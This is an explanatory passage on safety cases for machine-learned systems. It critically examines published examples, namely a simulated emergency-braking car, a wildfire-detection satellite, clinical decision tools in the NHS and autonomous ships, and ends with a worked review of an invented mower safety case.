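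Software can find this kind of conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the ban to one minute, which would always leave the robot at least a minute to report the fire. An explicit exception for fires would be better, because the robot could call immediately. The team also needs to decide how the robot should interpret silence. If the robot treats it as a lack of assent, the rule will delay help for someone who is unconscious.

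Other researchers have begun to use the method. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) derives nine rules for an assistive robot, but leaves severe physical problems to the robot's main program.

### Do principles from medicine suit other fields?

The four main principles in PRAISE come from biomedical ethics. Porter and colleagues defend them by pointing to more than 80 sets of AI principles that organisations published between 2014 and 2019. Reviews of these documents found broad agreement on values, and most of those values fit under the four principles.

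This shows that the principles cover familiar concerns, but not that they will resolve conflicts equally well outside medicine. Patients can usually refuse a treatment, but pedestrians have no such choice about sharing a city with robo-taxis. Porter and colleagues accept that a trusted regulator may consent on people's behalf when individual consent is impractical. This protects people much less, because the regulator can consent to something that many of them oppose.

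York's researchers use more than one list of ethical principles. Townsend and colleagues begin with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Two of these, keeping promises and making amends, are not separate principles in PRAISE. Porter and colleagues claim only that their principles are a credible basis for an argument, and accept that other approaches could work.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

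The test for whether any group bears risk without benefit covers only the groups listed in the matrices. Porter and colleagues leave open whether a team should include the miners who extract a system's raw materials, the workers who label its training images, or future generations. They recognise that a narrow scope makes the work manageable but can become wilful blindness.

Burr and Leslie see participation as necessary for legitimacy and as a defence against "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to improve its image. According to *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a UK government case study, wide participation may take significant time and staff, though teams can scale the work to the project.

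Participation does not guarantee agreement either. Townsend and colleagues warn that discussion can reveal deeper disagreements, some of which people may have to live with. In some cases, it can help to let each user choose. Their robot follows its rule about culturally appropriate clothing unless the user prefers otherwise, and the curtain rule could work the same way. For a shared system such as the taxis, a reviewer should ask who chose the representatives and whether their objections changed the design.

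### Does the diagram give false rigour?

A GSN diagram can use the same circle for a brake test and a committee's opinion about fairness, so a reader might give them similar weight. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled methods for measuring non-physical harms, non-financial benefits or constraints on autonomy.

They reply that PRAISE is meant to support human judgement and that nobody should automate it or treat it as a checklist. A team can also record uncertainty in the matrices. This is an advantage over a general assurance that a company takes ethics seriously, but only if readers can tell which claims rest on measurements and which on judgement. The University of York's *Our research priorities* includes work on who safety cases are for and what those readers need to find them persuasive.

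Formal rules pose the same danger. A checker can prove that two rules conflict, but people must decide which should take priority. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which defines a precise logic for such rules, still calls for an ethical review of the entire system. For the dressing robot, that review should include the reasons for giving distress priority over privacy and the views of anyone who disagreed.

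## Two worked safety cases, an emergency brake and a wildfire satellite

The stop-sign detector is an invented example, so nobody can check its safety case against real test results. Two teams have published much fuller AMLAS safety cases for models they trained and tested. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) covers a car's emergency brake. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) covers a satellite that reports fires.

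### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They limited the operating context to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A radar picks out any object that the car would reach within four seconds. SMIRK then passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a small version of YOLO. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes all of these checks.

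The team identified two hazards. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing if SMIRK brakes for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. SMIRK therefore leaves the decision to the driver whenever the second network flags an object as unfamiliar, which is reasonable only if the driver is still paying attention.

All the images are synthetic. The team scripted 4,928 scenes with one of eight pedestrian figures and 100 scenes with a plain shape, such as a cone or a cube. The data take up 185 GB. Each figure appears in only one of the three data sets, so the woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker in the verification images do not appear in the training data.

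### The test results

Most of SMIRK's requirements come from the Bosch and York pedestrian example. Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that did not help build the model, led its verification on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the unfamiliar-object check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
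| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second. It met both requirements easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image.

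The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Adding the second network solved that problem but caused the component to fail to meet the limit in the last row. Borg and colleagues count the 2.3% as a pass because they apply a limit of 3% in their results. But their written requirement says that 99% of runs must be free of repeated misses, which allows only 1%, and they do not explain the difference.

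This is the requirement about clustered misses that the Bosch and York researchers couldn't test because they had no software. SMIRK's developers did test it, and the figure was only 0.24% on their internal test data. The problem appeared when Infotiv used new pedestrians, which is a good reason to keep verification data away from developers.

### Why the construction worker looked unfamiliar

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. The team trained it on images of three figures: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual.

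In the verification images, the autoencoder rejected every plain shape and cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 extra misses happened within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker.

If the three figures appeared about equally often at that distance, as the totals suggest, the complete component missed the worker in about 9% of close images, which would exceed the 7% limit. The breakdown and the 9% are calculated from the published tables. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

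Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK also treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a single mistaken rejection could prevent the car from braking for a person at all. However, SMIRK avoided a collision in all four of the simulated driving tests that included the worker.

Those tests ran the whole system in road scenarios. The team reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position and speed to 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions still count as passes because the safety requirement is only that SMIRK start braking.

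In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. Braking as hard as in the first collision would have slowed it by roughly 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that the car braked at the first opportunity, but do not say why it lost almost no speed. An engineer would need to explain this before accepting the result.

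The scenarios with plain shapes, such as a floating cube, produced no ghost braking. This is weak evidence about real roads, where a car is more likely to meet a deer or a plastic bag. The team recognises that a simulator is a particularly poor source of non-pedestrian examples, because its scenes contain only what somebody has added.

### The cost of 34 documents

Following AMLAS, the SMIRK team assembled 34 items of documentation and evidence. Six are argument patterns adapted from York's templates, and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 include three data sets, the model, and the requirements, logs and test reports. Borg and colleagues conclude that even a very restricted operating context results in a large safety case.

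Six organisations took part in the two-year project, and industry provided half the funding. The team does not report the hours or money it spent on the safety case, and the two years also covered building SMIRK, so a company could not use these figures to budget for AMLAS. The figures do suggest that the work is too much for one engineer to add at the end of a project. *LLM Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (2025) describes writing such cases by hand as tedious and prone to error.

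The team spent some of its effort on problems that AMLAS does not address. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what. No partner would promise to host the data, so the team negotiated with AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, to host it.

The team found that AMLAS worked well alongside the car industry's own safety process, and that developers could start using it after building a prototype. But AMLAS left many details for the team to settle, and four of them were particularly difficult.

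One difficulty was how to write data requirements for images without pedestrians, which remains an open question for synthetic data. Another was what counts as a false positive. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the test counts a false positive, although braking would be correct. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on such terms and recommends internal training.

The developers also had to choose a measure for comparing models. YOLO's standard score gives 90% of its weight to an average over increasingly strict tests of box accuracy. They replaced it with a single, simpler measure that a reviewer could understand. Finally, they gave the autoencoder only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape, because using the whole image hid the differences between objects.

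Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations. None of AMLAS's authors wrote it, but the SMIRK team invited them to give a workshop, so it is less clear how well a team would manage with only the published guidance.

### A satellite that reports wildfires

Hawkins and Picardi, who helped to write AMLAS, developed the wildfire case with Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company, in a demonstrator project paid for by York's programme. The plan is for eight small satellites to photograph Oregon and for a neural network on each to mark any burning areas. A full image takes up 20.4 MB and a text alert takes up 5 kB. A satellite could send 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds, but 30 images would take an entire eight-minute pass over the ground station.

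The safety analysis found two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. Four system requirements follow from these hazards.

| System requirement | Requirement for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark no point 6 or more pixels (180 m) outside the fire | Met in internal tests, but one verification image failed |
| Warn within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because timing depends mainly on orbits and communications | Outside the component's safety case |
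| Identify 95% of fires | The same, for fires above a set intensity | 99.2% in internal tests |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | No more than 52 a month | Between 0 and 96 in simulation, depending on the criteria |

An alert could pass its test and still miss the 200-metre location requirement. The test allows an error of 180 metres from the label, but the data requirements also allow the label to extend up to 6 pixels outside the real fire. If a label is wrong by 180 metres and the model adds a similar error in the same direction, the alert could be about 360 metres out.

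### Following the false-alarm limit

The limit of 52 comes from NASA's FIRMS, an existing fire-detection service. In an average month, FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires in the United States, of which about 52 are false. Hawkins and colleagues apply this national figure to Oregon, which covers less than 3% of the country. If false alarms were evenly spread, FIRMS would raise only one or two a month there. Fires are not evenly spread, but the limit is still probably much looser than FIRMS's performance in Oregon.

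The developers tested the model on square tiles 48 pixels wide. They counted a false positive if the predicted and true fire-free areas had an intersection over union below 0.99. A tile contains 2,304 pixels, so the model could mark 23 pixels of a fire-free tile as burning without it counting as a false positive. At 30 metres to a pixel, that is a false fire of about two hectares. The system is meant to report real fires much smaller than this, so it would presumably report the false one too.

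The model produced no false positives in 1,000 tiles. Even without the problem of the 0.99 threshold, this result would show only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3% per tile, with 95% confidence. A full image contains about 1,400 tiles, so a model with that rate would raise about four false alarms per image on average, and each satellite processes an image every five seconds.

The final test ran the model on hardware in a simulated mission, using real satellite images of Oregon. The team had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times of day. It inspected the detections by eye instead, and used three sets of criteria for the ambiguous ones:

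| Criteria | Fires missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model met the limit under the first two sets of criteria and "marginally missed" it under the third, but the third count, 96, is almost twice the limit of 52. The counts also appear to come from a single pass over Oregon, while the limit is for a month. A second pass like the first would bring the moderate count to 54, which is also over the limit. As a share of all detections, the moderate figure is 2.85%, compared with about 1% for FIRMS. Readers can easily trace the requirement from hazard to test in the safety case, but the test does not show that the model meets it.

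### Failure over cities

People from a different organisation than the model's developers collected the verification images, choosing difficult examples from several countries, including urban ones from Tokyo. The model raised many false alarms in every urban image, although urban land was part of its intended operating context.

The training data may be partly to blame. They came mostly from South America, and a set of rules generated the labels automatically. Hawkins and colleagues warn that these rules can mislabel intense heat in a city as fire, and a model trained on such labels could learn the same error.

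The team responds by recording urban areas as a limitation of use. Testing exposed a weakness and the team narrowed the claim, which is how AMLAS should work. But the satellites would still pass over Oregon's cities, so the operator would have to filter out alerts from built-up areas. That might lose warnings of real fires at the edges of those areas, where many people live.

### Who could have rejected these cases?

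| | SMIRK | Wildfire satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Swedish researchers and companies | Two of AMLAS's authors and Craft Prospect |
| System | Simulated car | Planned satellites, with the model running in a mission simulator |
| Images | Synthetic | Real |
| Independent testing | By a project partner that did not build the model | On images collected by another organisation |
| Public evidence | Code, data and documents | Published paper, with data on request |
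| Use in service | None | None at the time of publication |

Both teams separated verification from development, which exposed problems that internal testing had missed. But everyone involved belonged to the project, and neither team had to convince a regulator or an outside safety assessor with the power to stop deployment. Borg and colleagues treat journal peer review as a review of their safety case, but a journal decides only whether to publish the paper.

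The SMIRK case is easier for an outsider to challenge because the evidence is public. Anyone can find the construction worker in the tables, download the images and investigate. The wildfire case has more realistic images, but a critic would have to ask the authors for the data.

The two cases show that teams can complete the steps of AMLAS. They don't show that doing so prevents harm, because neither provides evidence about accidents in service and nobody has compared a fleet of cars or a fire service that used AMLAS with one that did not.

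### Newer cases are less complete

Three newer public safety cases, from 2025 and 2026, are narrower in scope, and only two of them build on AMLAS. The Baidu Apollo paper uses an AMLAS-based method to manually write a safety case for software that predicts how other road users will move. It then tests whether a large language model can produce one automatically. It also notes that confidentiality makes complete safety cases hard for researchers to obtain.

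*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language. The work comes mainly from York University in Canada, which has no connection with the University of York, and uses the team's own method. The case covers a hazard that does not arise with SMIRK, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. SimLingo must reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones. The case applies only to a simulator, and the team plans to add arguments about ambiguous or malicious instructions.

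York's own newest example, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), ends in rejection. The paper adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. Its simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
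|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 and do not deploy it. The general result is also weaker than it looks, because the requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission but the test reports an average. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions that lasted well over 20.

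## Use in hospitals and on ships

York's researchers worked on a tool that pathologists at three NHS centres have used to help diagnose prostate cancer. This project went further than those on the emergency brake and the wildfire satellite because there are results from real patients. The researchers also worked on a system that recommends drug doses in intensive care and another that listens to emergency calls.

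### Teaching a model to avoid dangerous doses

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can also cause serious harm. Doctors do not agree on the best doses.

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system divides a patient's records into four-hour blocks, matches each block to one of 750 patient states, and suggests doses for that state. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients from a Boston database.

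The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, but *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied its principles to this system. The model originally received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care, and a penalty if not. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, noticed that no fixed rule stopped the model from recommending an obviously dangerous dose.

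The clinicians on the team agreed on four treatments that are usually wrong, though they could not specify the right dose for every patient. The team then counted how often doctors in the database had chosen those treatments.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | How often doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
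| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The team retrained the model with an extra penalty of 30 points for each unsafe treatment. They chose this figure by trial and error, as enough to change the model's behaviour. The results cover 984,269 decision points:

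| Who chose the treatment | Unsafe choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Revised model | 18,929 | 1.9% |

(The doctors' figures in the first table add up to 1,000 more than this total, possibly because one decision can fall into two categories.)

Retraining removed only 6% of the original model's unsafe recommendations, because a penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. The model also makes the same recommendation for every patient in a given state, so it may not distinguish a patient just above a blood pressure limit from one just below. A conventional program could check each patient's actual measurements and flag all 18,929 cases. A warning would be better than a ban, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages.

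That exception also weakens the comparison with doctors, who may have had good reasons that the database does not record. Some patients were probably near the end of life, and their doctors may have chosen not to treat their low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude such patients but accept that some remained.

The counts also come from the training data, not from separate verification data. The researchers left out AMLAS's work on data management and deployment testing, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". They planned to test the system next with clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describes most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

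### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

When someone's heart stops at home, survival may depend on the person who answers the emergency call. The call taker has to recognise the cardiac arrest, send an ambulance and tell a bystander how to perform CPR. Each minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by 10%, according to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*. Call takers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

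The ASSIST project set out to adapt a tool from the Danish company Corti, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan to interview people in the ambulance service about the tool's safety and to build a clinical safety case from documents, an analysis of the model and conversations with Corti.

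The interviews matter because the tool helps only if a call taker acts on its alerts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest and that call takers recognise 75 of them. A tool detects 80% of cardiac arrests, whether or not the call taker has recognised them, and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other calls. Call takers would then receive 278 alerts:

| Type of alert | Number |
|---|---|
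| A cardiac arrest that the call taker had missed | 20 |
| A cardiac arrest that the call taker had already recognised | 60 |
| A false alarm | 198 |

Only one alert in fourteen would reveal a cardiac arrest that the call taker had missed. These figures are illustrative, not results from Wales. If call takers learned to dismiss the alerts, the tool could keep its 80% detection rate but save very few people. Testing the model on recorded calls would not show this problem.

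The Welsh service had not deployed the tool when the University of York reported on the project's impact. The university considers the project a success because it prepared the service to use other AI in future. That may be true, but the project provides no evidence that the safety work prevented a death or an unsafe decision in Wales.

### A prostate cancer tool in three NHS centres

To diagnose prostate cancer, a pathologist examines thin slices of biopsy tissue on slides and grades any cancer by how abnormal it looks. Paige Prostate Suite, from the American company Paige, analyses digital images of the slides and classifies each one as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single most suspicious point, maps all the suspicious tissue and suggests a grade. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

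*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines what could go wrong when a particular hospital connects an AI tool to its own systems. Regulators had already approved the tool's cancer detector. The researchers mapped the work from biopsy to diagnosis, then identified eight hazards by applying guidewords such as "omission" and "late" to each flow of information.

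| Hazard | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| The tool misses cancer on a slide | Moderate |
| It reports cancer on a benign slide | Moderate |
| It recognises a cancerous slide but marks a benign point | Minor |
| Its map leaves out some of the cancer | Minor |
| Its map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Moderate |
| Its map shows only benign tissue | Minor |
| Its grade differs from the pathologist's | Moderate |
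| Its results arrive late | Minor |

The third hazard can arise even when the tool classifies a slide correctly. In an earlier study, a pathologist and the tool both correctly identified cancer on a slide. But the tool marked a benign point, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. A score for slide classification would still count the tool's answer as correct.

The version in the earlier study had no tissue map. In the hospital, the tool again marked a benign point on a cancerous slide, but the map highlighted the cancer, which was 0.6 mm long. The map therefore reduced one risk, but it could be wrong in the three ways listed in the table.

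Jia and colleagues rate the harm from a wrongly marked point as negligible because pathologists in the deployment still found the cancer. They acknowledge that this rating would change if pathologists came to trust the tool and stopped searching the rest of the slide.

Another risk arose because the hospital's privacy rules kept patients' identities from Paige's system. The hospital's software removed them from the images and matched the results to patients afterwards, so a mistake could give one patient another's result. Improving Paige's model could not have reduced this risk, but the hospital's IT specialists reduced it by creating a separate link for each patient.

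### How new were the hazards?

Paige's own hazard log already listed incorrect grading or measurement of cancer as a general hazard, and the hospital study divided it into four more specific ones. Paterson and colleagues describe these hazards as new, as do Jia and colleagues in their conclusion, but the comparison with Paige's log supports the weaker claim that they are more specific.

The extra detail is still useful. A pathologist can check a warning that the map may include benign tissue when samples lie close together, but has little to look for if the warning is only "incorrect measurement". Removing patients' identities also created a way for results to reach the wrong patient, which depended on how this hospital had set up its systems.

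The resulting safety case sets out the controls for each hazard in GSN, but it is incomplete because all five of its lowest-level claims still lack evidence. Jia and colleagues expected the evidence to come from the hospital's safety team and the wider study of the tool. They had too little operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurred, so they estimated the probabilities by judgement. Two of the people who wrote the paper worked for Paige, so an independent reviewer should check the ratings.

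### What happened when pathologists used it

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the wider study, which covered 1,613 cases at three NHS centres. The tool assisted with 1,049 of them.

In one phase, pathologists at two centres completed their reports before seeing the tool's results. They then changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected treatment. The third centre ended this phase after 11 cases because the extra data entry took too long.

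In the final phase, pathologists could consult the tool at any time. At one centre, the average reporting time was 30 hours shorter than before pathologists had the tool. The share of cases in which pathologists ordered extra stains, which help to distinguish cancer from benign tissue, also fell at all three centres.

The fall in staining may save money, but it also affects the safety case. Jia and colleagues list these stains as a control against missed cancers and false alarms. If pathologists order fewer of them because the tool's result seems certain, the stains will catch fewer of its mistakes. Browning and colleagues regard the avoided tests as unnecessary, but the safety case would need evidence for this, such as the results of staining a random sample of the cases that pathologists had decided not to stain.

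The tool also changed how at least one pathologist worked before seeing its results. The pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and thought about ordering a stain, but recorded the case as benign, knowing that the tool would check it next. The tool flagged the area, and the stain led to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. The case is one of the 21 changes, although the pathologist might have found the cancer without the tool. If the tool had missed it, relying on the second check could have delayed the diagnosis.

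The study could also miss some of the tool's errors, because Browning and colleagues measured accuracy against the final report, which the pathologist wrote with the tool's help. A cancer that both the tool and the pathologist missed would not count as an error.

### NHS guidance for manufacturers

NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England, worked with York to adapt AMLAS for healthcare. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) began their *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* by holding three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One made a tool that reads breast X-rays, and the other made a tool that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care.

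Both manufacturers judged safety mostly by their models' performance. The second required an "area under the curve" above 0.80, which means that, given a randomly chosen patient who would need unplanned care and another who would not, the model would give the first a higher risk score more than 80% of the time. The figure does not show which patients the model ranks wrongly or what happens to them. Neither manufacturer explicitly derived its model's requirements from hazards in the wider care system, as AMLAS requires. One participant said engineers might see safety as extra work that took them away from their main job.

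NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* followed, and manufacturers should read it alongside AMLAS. It makes several additions:

- **Clinicians:** the manufacturer should involve them at specific points, such as describing the care pathway, checking the data and testing the installed tool.
- **Rare conditions:** high overall accuracy says little about a disease with only a few examples in the data, so the manufacturer should justify each performance measure it uses.
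- **Qualities that are hard to measure:** engineers and clinicians should agree early on what the tool needs in order to be explainable or trustworthy.
- **Changing data:** the manufacturer should set a safety requirement for data drift, in which new patients gradually come to differ from those in the training data.
- **Bias:** records from the target hospital can still be biased, because staff, equipment and patient populations change over time.

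Under the last theme of the guidance, the manufacturer should agree with the hospital on who will integrate the tool, monitor it and manage changes. The guidance does not give hospitals their own version of AMLAS. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that one standard, DCB0129, applies to developers and another, DCB0160, to organisations that adopt a product. Both require a risk assessment, so a hospital cannot leave all the safety work to the manufacturer.

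### What York's own projects overlooked

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects that York's programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, four in the car industry and three at sea. The reviewers checked whether the project teams had considered the "work system", meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that a new technology joins.

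Only the Welsh ambulance project used a formal method to understand that whole system. Several others, though a minority, analysed how people and machines could interact dangerously. More projects consulted users or other interested parties. One driving project called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take back control, but Preston and colleagues thought the framework neglected the wider setting.

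They criticise the AI Clinician project on similar grounds, because at several stages of AMLAS the team could have studied how intensive care staff would use the system. The four unsafe treatments cover what the model might recommend, but not a nurse who is too busy to question a recommendation or a doctor who assumes somebody else has checked it.

Preston and colleagues are candid for a York team reviewing York's own programme, but their review does not show that any project missed a real hazard. They judged afterwards where a wider analysis could have helped. To test this, one team could analyse a system with such a method and another team without it, then both could compare their lists of hazards with what goes wrong in use.

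### One operator and several ships

One of the three maritime projects studied how an autonomous ship can stay within safe limits when it leaves its planned path. Another developed software to detect faults in marine vehicles and consulted a panel about how people would work with it. The third examined the legal position of seafarers on board and in remote control centres.

An autonomous ship still depends on ports, maintenance crews and navigation services. Its operator may sit on shore and supervise several ships. Preston and colleagues warn that these operators may have too much to attend to, or may not understand a ship's situation when they need to intervene.

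Suppose an operator supervises five ships, each of which needs attention 10% of the time. If these periods are independent, then whenever one ship needs help, the chance that at least one of the others does too is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Fog or a communications fault could affect all five ships at once. A safety case based on tests in which each ship had an operator's full attention would miss this problem. The company would also need to justify how many ships it gives each operator, and it could change that number long after the developer had finished testing.

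### A pilot's task in a cross-current

A maritime pilot is a mariner with detailed local knowledge who boards a visiting ship and guides it into port. One of the pilot's tasks is to keep the ship in a narrow channel while the tide pushes it sideways.

Imagine a ship 200 metres long and 30 metres wide, moving through the water at 8 knots. A current of 2 knots flows straight across the channel. To stay on course, the ship must point into the current at an angle θ, where

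sin θ = 2 ÷ 8, so θ ≈ 14.5°

Because it is moving at an angle, the ship takes up more of the channel:

200 sin θ + 30 cos θ ≈ 79 metres

In a channel 150 metres wide, this leaves about 35 metres on each side. Now suppose the tide table wrongly predicts a current of 1 knot and an autonomous system steers for that. The ship would drift sideways at about half a metre per second. Starting from the middle, it would reach the edge of the channel in about a minute and a half. (These figures are illustrations, not York's.)

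An autonomous system could use satellite positioning to measure the drift and correct the ship's heading, perhaps more precisely than a person. But a pilot may also arrange for a tug to push, agree with an approaching ship which of them will wait, and make sure the crew understands the plan. A system that replaced the pilot would need some way to do all this. If the system only supported the pilot, for example by displaying the ship's predicted path, the team would need to check that the screen did not distract the pilot from a small boat ahead.

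SACE can cover these concerns if the team includes them in the operating context. For example, the team could include a scenario in which the tug's crew does not hear a request. The developer could specify how the ship should respond, but the port and the tug company would decide how to train the crew and which radio channel to use.

### Risks that the developer does not control

Paige, which makes a prostate cancer detection tool, faces the same difficulty. It can test its detector, but the hospital decides how to handle patients' identities, and pathologists decide when to order a stain. Both decisions affect the risk to patients, and either can change while the model stays the same. Similarly, a port might change its traffic rules without telling the company that trained a ship's navigation system.

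Jia and colleagues propose a second stage of regulation, which would examine a medical tool in the place where it will be used. This would address the right problem, but it would give hospitals a lot of work. The three NHS centres connected the same tool to their systems in three different ways, so an analysis of one could not simply cover the others. One centre could not keep up with the data entry even in a funded study. The hospital with the privacy problem had its own IT specialists to solve it, but a smaller hospital could buy the same approved tool and have no one to do that work.

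## How to judge a finished safety case

A small hospital that buys an approved AI tool may receive a safety case with it, and someone there has to decide whether to believe the safety case. Regulators face the same task. These reviewers usually did not build the system and cannot repeat its tests, so they have to judge the case from its argument and supporting documents.

### A short argument with several faults

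Suppose a company offers a council a driverless mower that uses a camera and a learned detector to avoid people. This invented safety case supports the sale:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The mower is acceptably safe for use in public parks |
| Context C1 | Hazard log with two entries: the mower runs into a person, or it leaves the grass |
| Assumption A1 | Visitors keep clear of a moving mower |
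| Goal G2 | The mower stops before it reaches a person |
| Solution Sn1 (for G2) | The detector found the person in 99.2% of 5,000 test photographs |
| Goal G3 | The mower stays on the grass |
| Solution Sn2 (for G3) | It never left the marked area in 200 hours of trials in a fenced field |
| Goal G4 | A competent team developed the mower |
| Solution Sn3 (for G4) | Quality certificate |

The reviewer starts with the top claim, G1, and its context. G1 covers public parks in general, but the company ran its trials in one fenced field. The context doesn't limit the weather, the slope or the time of day, or define "acceptably safe". The company could narrow the claim to parks that close during mowing, which would make it much easier to support.

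The next step is to check the assumptions. A1 is false for a toddler or for somebody asleep on the grass, and it assumes away most of the hazard that G2 is supposed to address. Unwritten assumptions are harder to spot, but one way to find them is to ask what else must be true for the evidence to support the claim. For Sn1 to support G2, the detector must react early enough, the brakes must work on wet grass, and the photographs must resemble the view from a camera close to the ground.

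The reviewer then checks each piece of evidence against its claim. G2 is about stopping, but Sn1 only measures recognition, so even a perfect score would not show whether the brakes work. The reviewer should also ask to see the 40 photographs in which the detector missed the person. If they all show people lying down, the detector may miss almost everyone who lies down.

Sn2 is relevant to G3, but 200 hours is a short trial. If the mower left the grass at random, λ times an hour on average, the chance of it never leaving during the trial would be e^(−200λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 0.015, so the trial cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a mower that leaves the grass every 67 hours on average. At 35 hours of mowing a week, that is about once a fortnight.

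The limit in each requirement is also worth comparing with the limit in the test report, because the two differed in the emergency brake case.

### Searching for what is missing

A mower blade can throw a stone at somebody well outside the mower's path, but C1 does not list this hazard. To find such gaps, the reviewer can read accident reports for ordinary mowers and hazard logs for similar products, and talk to the council's gardeners.

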